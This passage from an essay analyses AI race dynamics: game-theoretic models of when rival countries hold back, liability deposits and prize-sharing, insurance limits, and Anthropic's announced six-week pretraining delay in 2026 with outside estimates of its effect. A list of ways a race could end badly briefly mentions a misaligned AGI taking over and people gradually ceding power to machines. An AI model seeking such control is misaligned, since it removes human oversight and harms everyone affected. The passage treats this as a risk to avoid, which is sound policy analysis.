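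Earnings before AGI arrives can also support restraint. Suppose c is only $1 trillion, low enough that the two countries would race if they decided only once. In a version of the RAND model with repeated rounds and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each, both will still hold back if doing so earns each of them at least $156 billion more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance rises to 50%, the extra earnings must reach $1.4 trillion per round, so cooperation is harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive sooner.

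Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in no country's interest, not even the likely winner's. They begin with several separate ways a race could end badly, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. A misaligned AGI might take over, or the people who control an obedient one might misuse it. A country that expected to lose might start a war to stop its rival from finishing. Repeated disruptions might make society collapse, or people might gradually hand over power to machines that each did as they were told.

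They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. If it couldn't, coming first would be worth less. They argue that cooperation and deterrence can influence whether a rival races at all. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that if one country races, the other becomes more likely to.

Supporters of racing reply that a slowdown would delay cures for diseases, as well as safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study. These are good reasons to want progress, but they don't justify skipping tests to finish a few weeks before someone else.

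#### Liability and customers

A government could change the payoffs by making a company pay if it deploys an unsafe machine. Tan suggests that the company deposit money beforehand and forfeit it if it deploys without independent safety certification, so that the penalty doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue. To make the leader as cautious as society would want, the deposit has to be twice D, because two rivals bear the damage. In the example that is $200 trillion, which Tan admits nobody could pay. A smaller deposit would still help, especially against disasters that people survive.

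Sharing the prize would also help. In the example, promising the follower about 49% of the machine's value would have the same effect as the $200 trillion deposit. No current developer would agree to that voluntarily, and OpenAI has already removed the much looser limits on its investors' profits.

Insurers often make customers take precautions, but Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Without full cover, premiums won't rise enough to reflect the danger.

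A developer may lose customers by being cautious as well as by being careless. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The prospectus warns that the dispute may lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all.

Amodei expects staff and customers to be a strong influence for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies, he writes, almost always become more interested in the practice. This would spread good habits with little effort, though his only evidence is his own experience. It works best for precautions that rivals can afford to copy.

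### Anthropic's delay

The same essay, published on 30 November 2026, provides a test of these theories. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The extra time was mainly for protecting the model's trained parameters from theft and improving its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision.

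Under the simplest racing models, a company shouldn't slow down on its own, and Anthropic's prospectus had not suggested that it would. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the prospectus presented most measures for slowing AI development as something the whole industry would have to do together, and warned that Anthropic would lose to rivals if it did not succeed in using AI to build better AI. A month later, however, Anthropic had slowed one part of its work without waiting for anyone else.

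Amodei calls the six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Anthropic's other research continues, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

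In the ten-year example, finishing two and a half days later would cost a builder about $100 million if it keeps 2% of the machine's value, or $2.6 billion if it keeps 50%. Lowering its chance of being first by one percentage point would cost it $7.7 billion with the 2% share, or $193 billion with the 50% share. The delay is therefore strong evidence of restraint only if Anthropic expected it to help a rival get ahead.

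Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models to improve AI could matter more. Lifland estimates that if the company kept it up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first date by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

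Other parts of the announcement have clearer commercial costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Those people could have been improving products instead. Pausing general releases also gives up sales.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that a safer company would attract more customers and less regulation. But there were also rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which some investors may have seen as a sign of a very capable model. One morning's share price isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but the rise counts against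 the idea that shareholders will punish any delay.

Shareholders couldn't easily have stopped it anyway. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Both make Anthropic less like Miller's public company and more like the private firms that Hanson expected to think about worlds where money is useless.

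The same founders may still have non-financial reasons to race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that fast development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it and 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Tan's saviour premium puts a value on that difference, which is $20 trillion if a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Amodei denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

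Another commenter asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out from the announcement alone, but the evaluators working inside the company might be able to.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's promises will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". A delay of two or three days is too short to be that test. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone training again if needed. If a rival is clearly ahead in January and the model's security is still not good enough, Anthropic will have to choose between its safety standard and its chance of being first.
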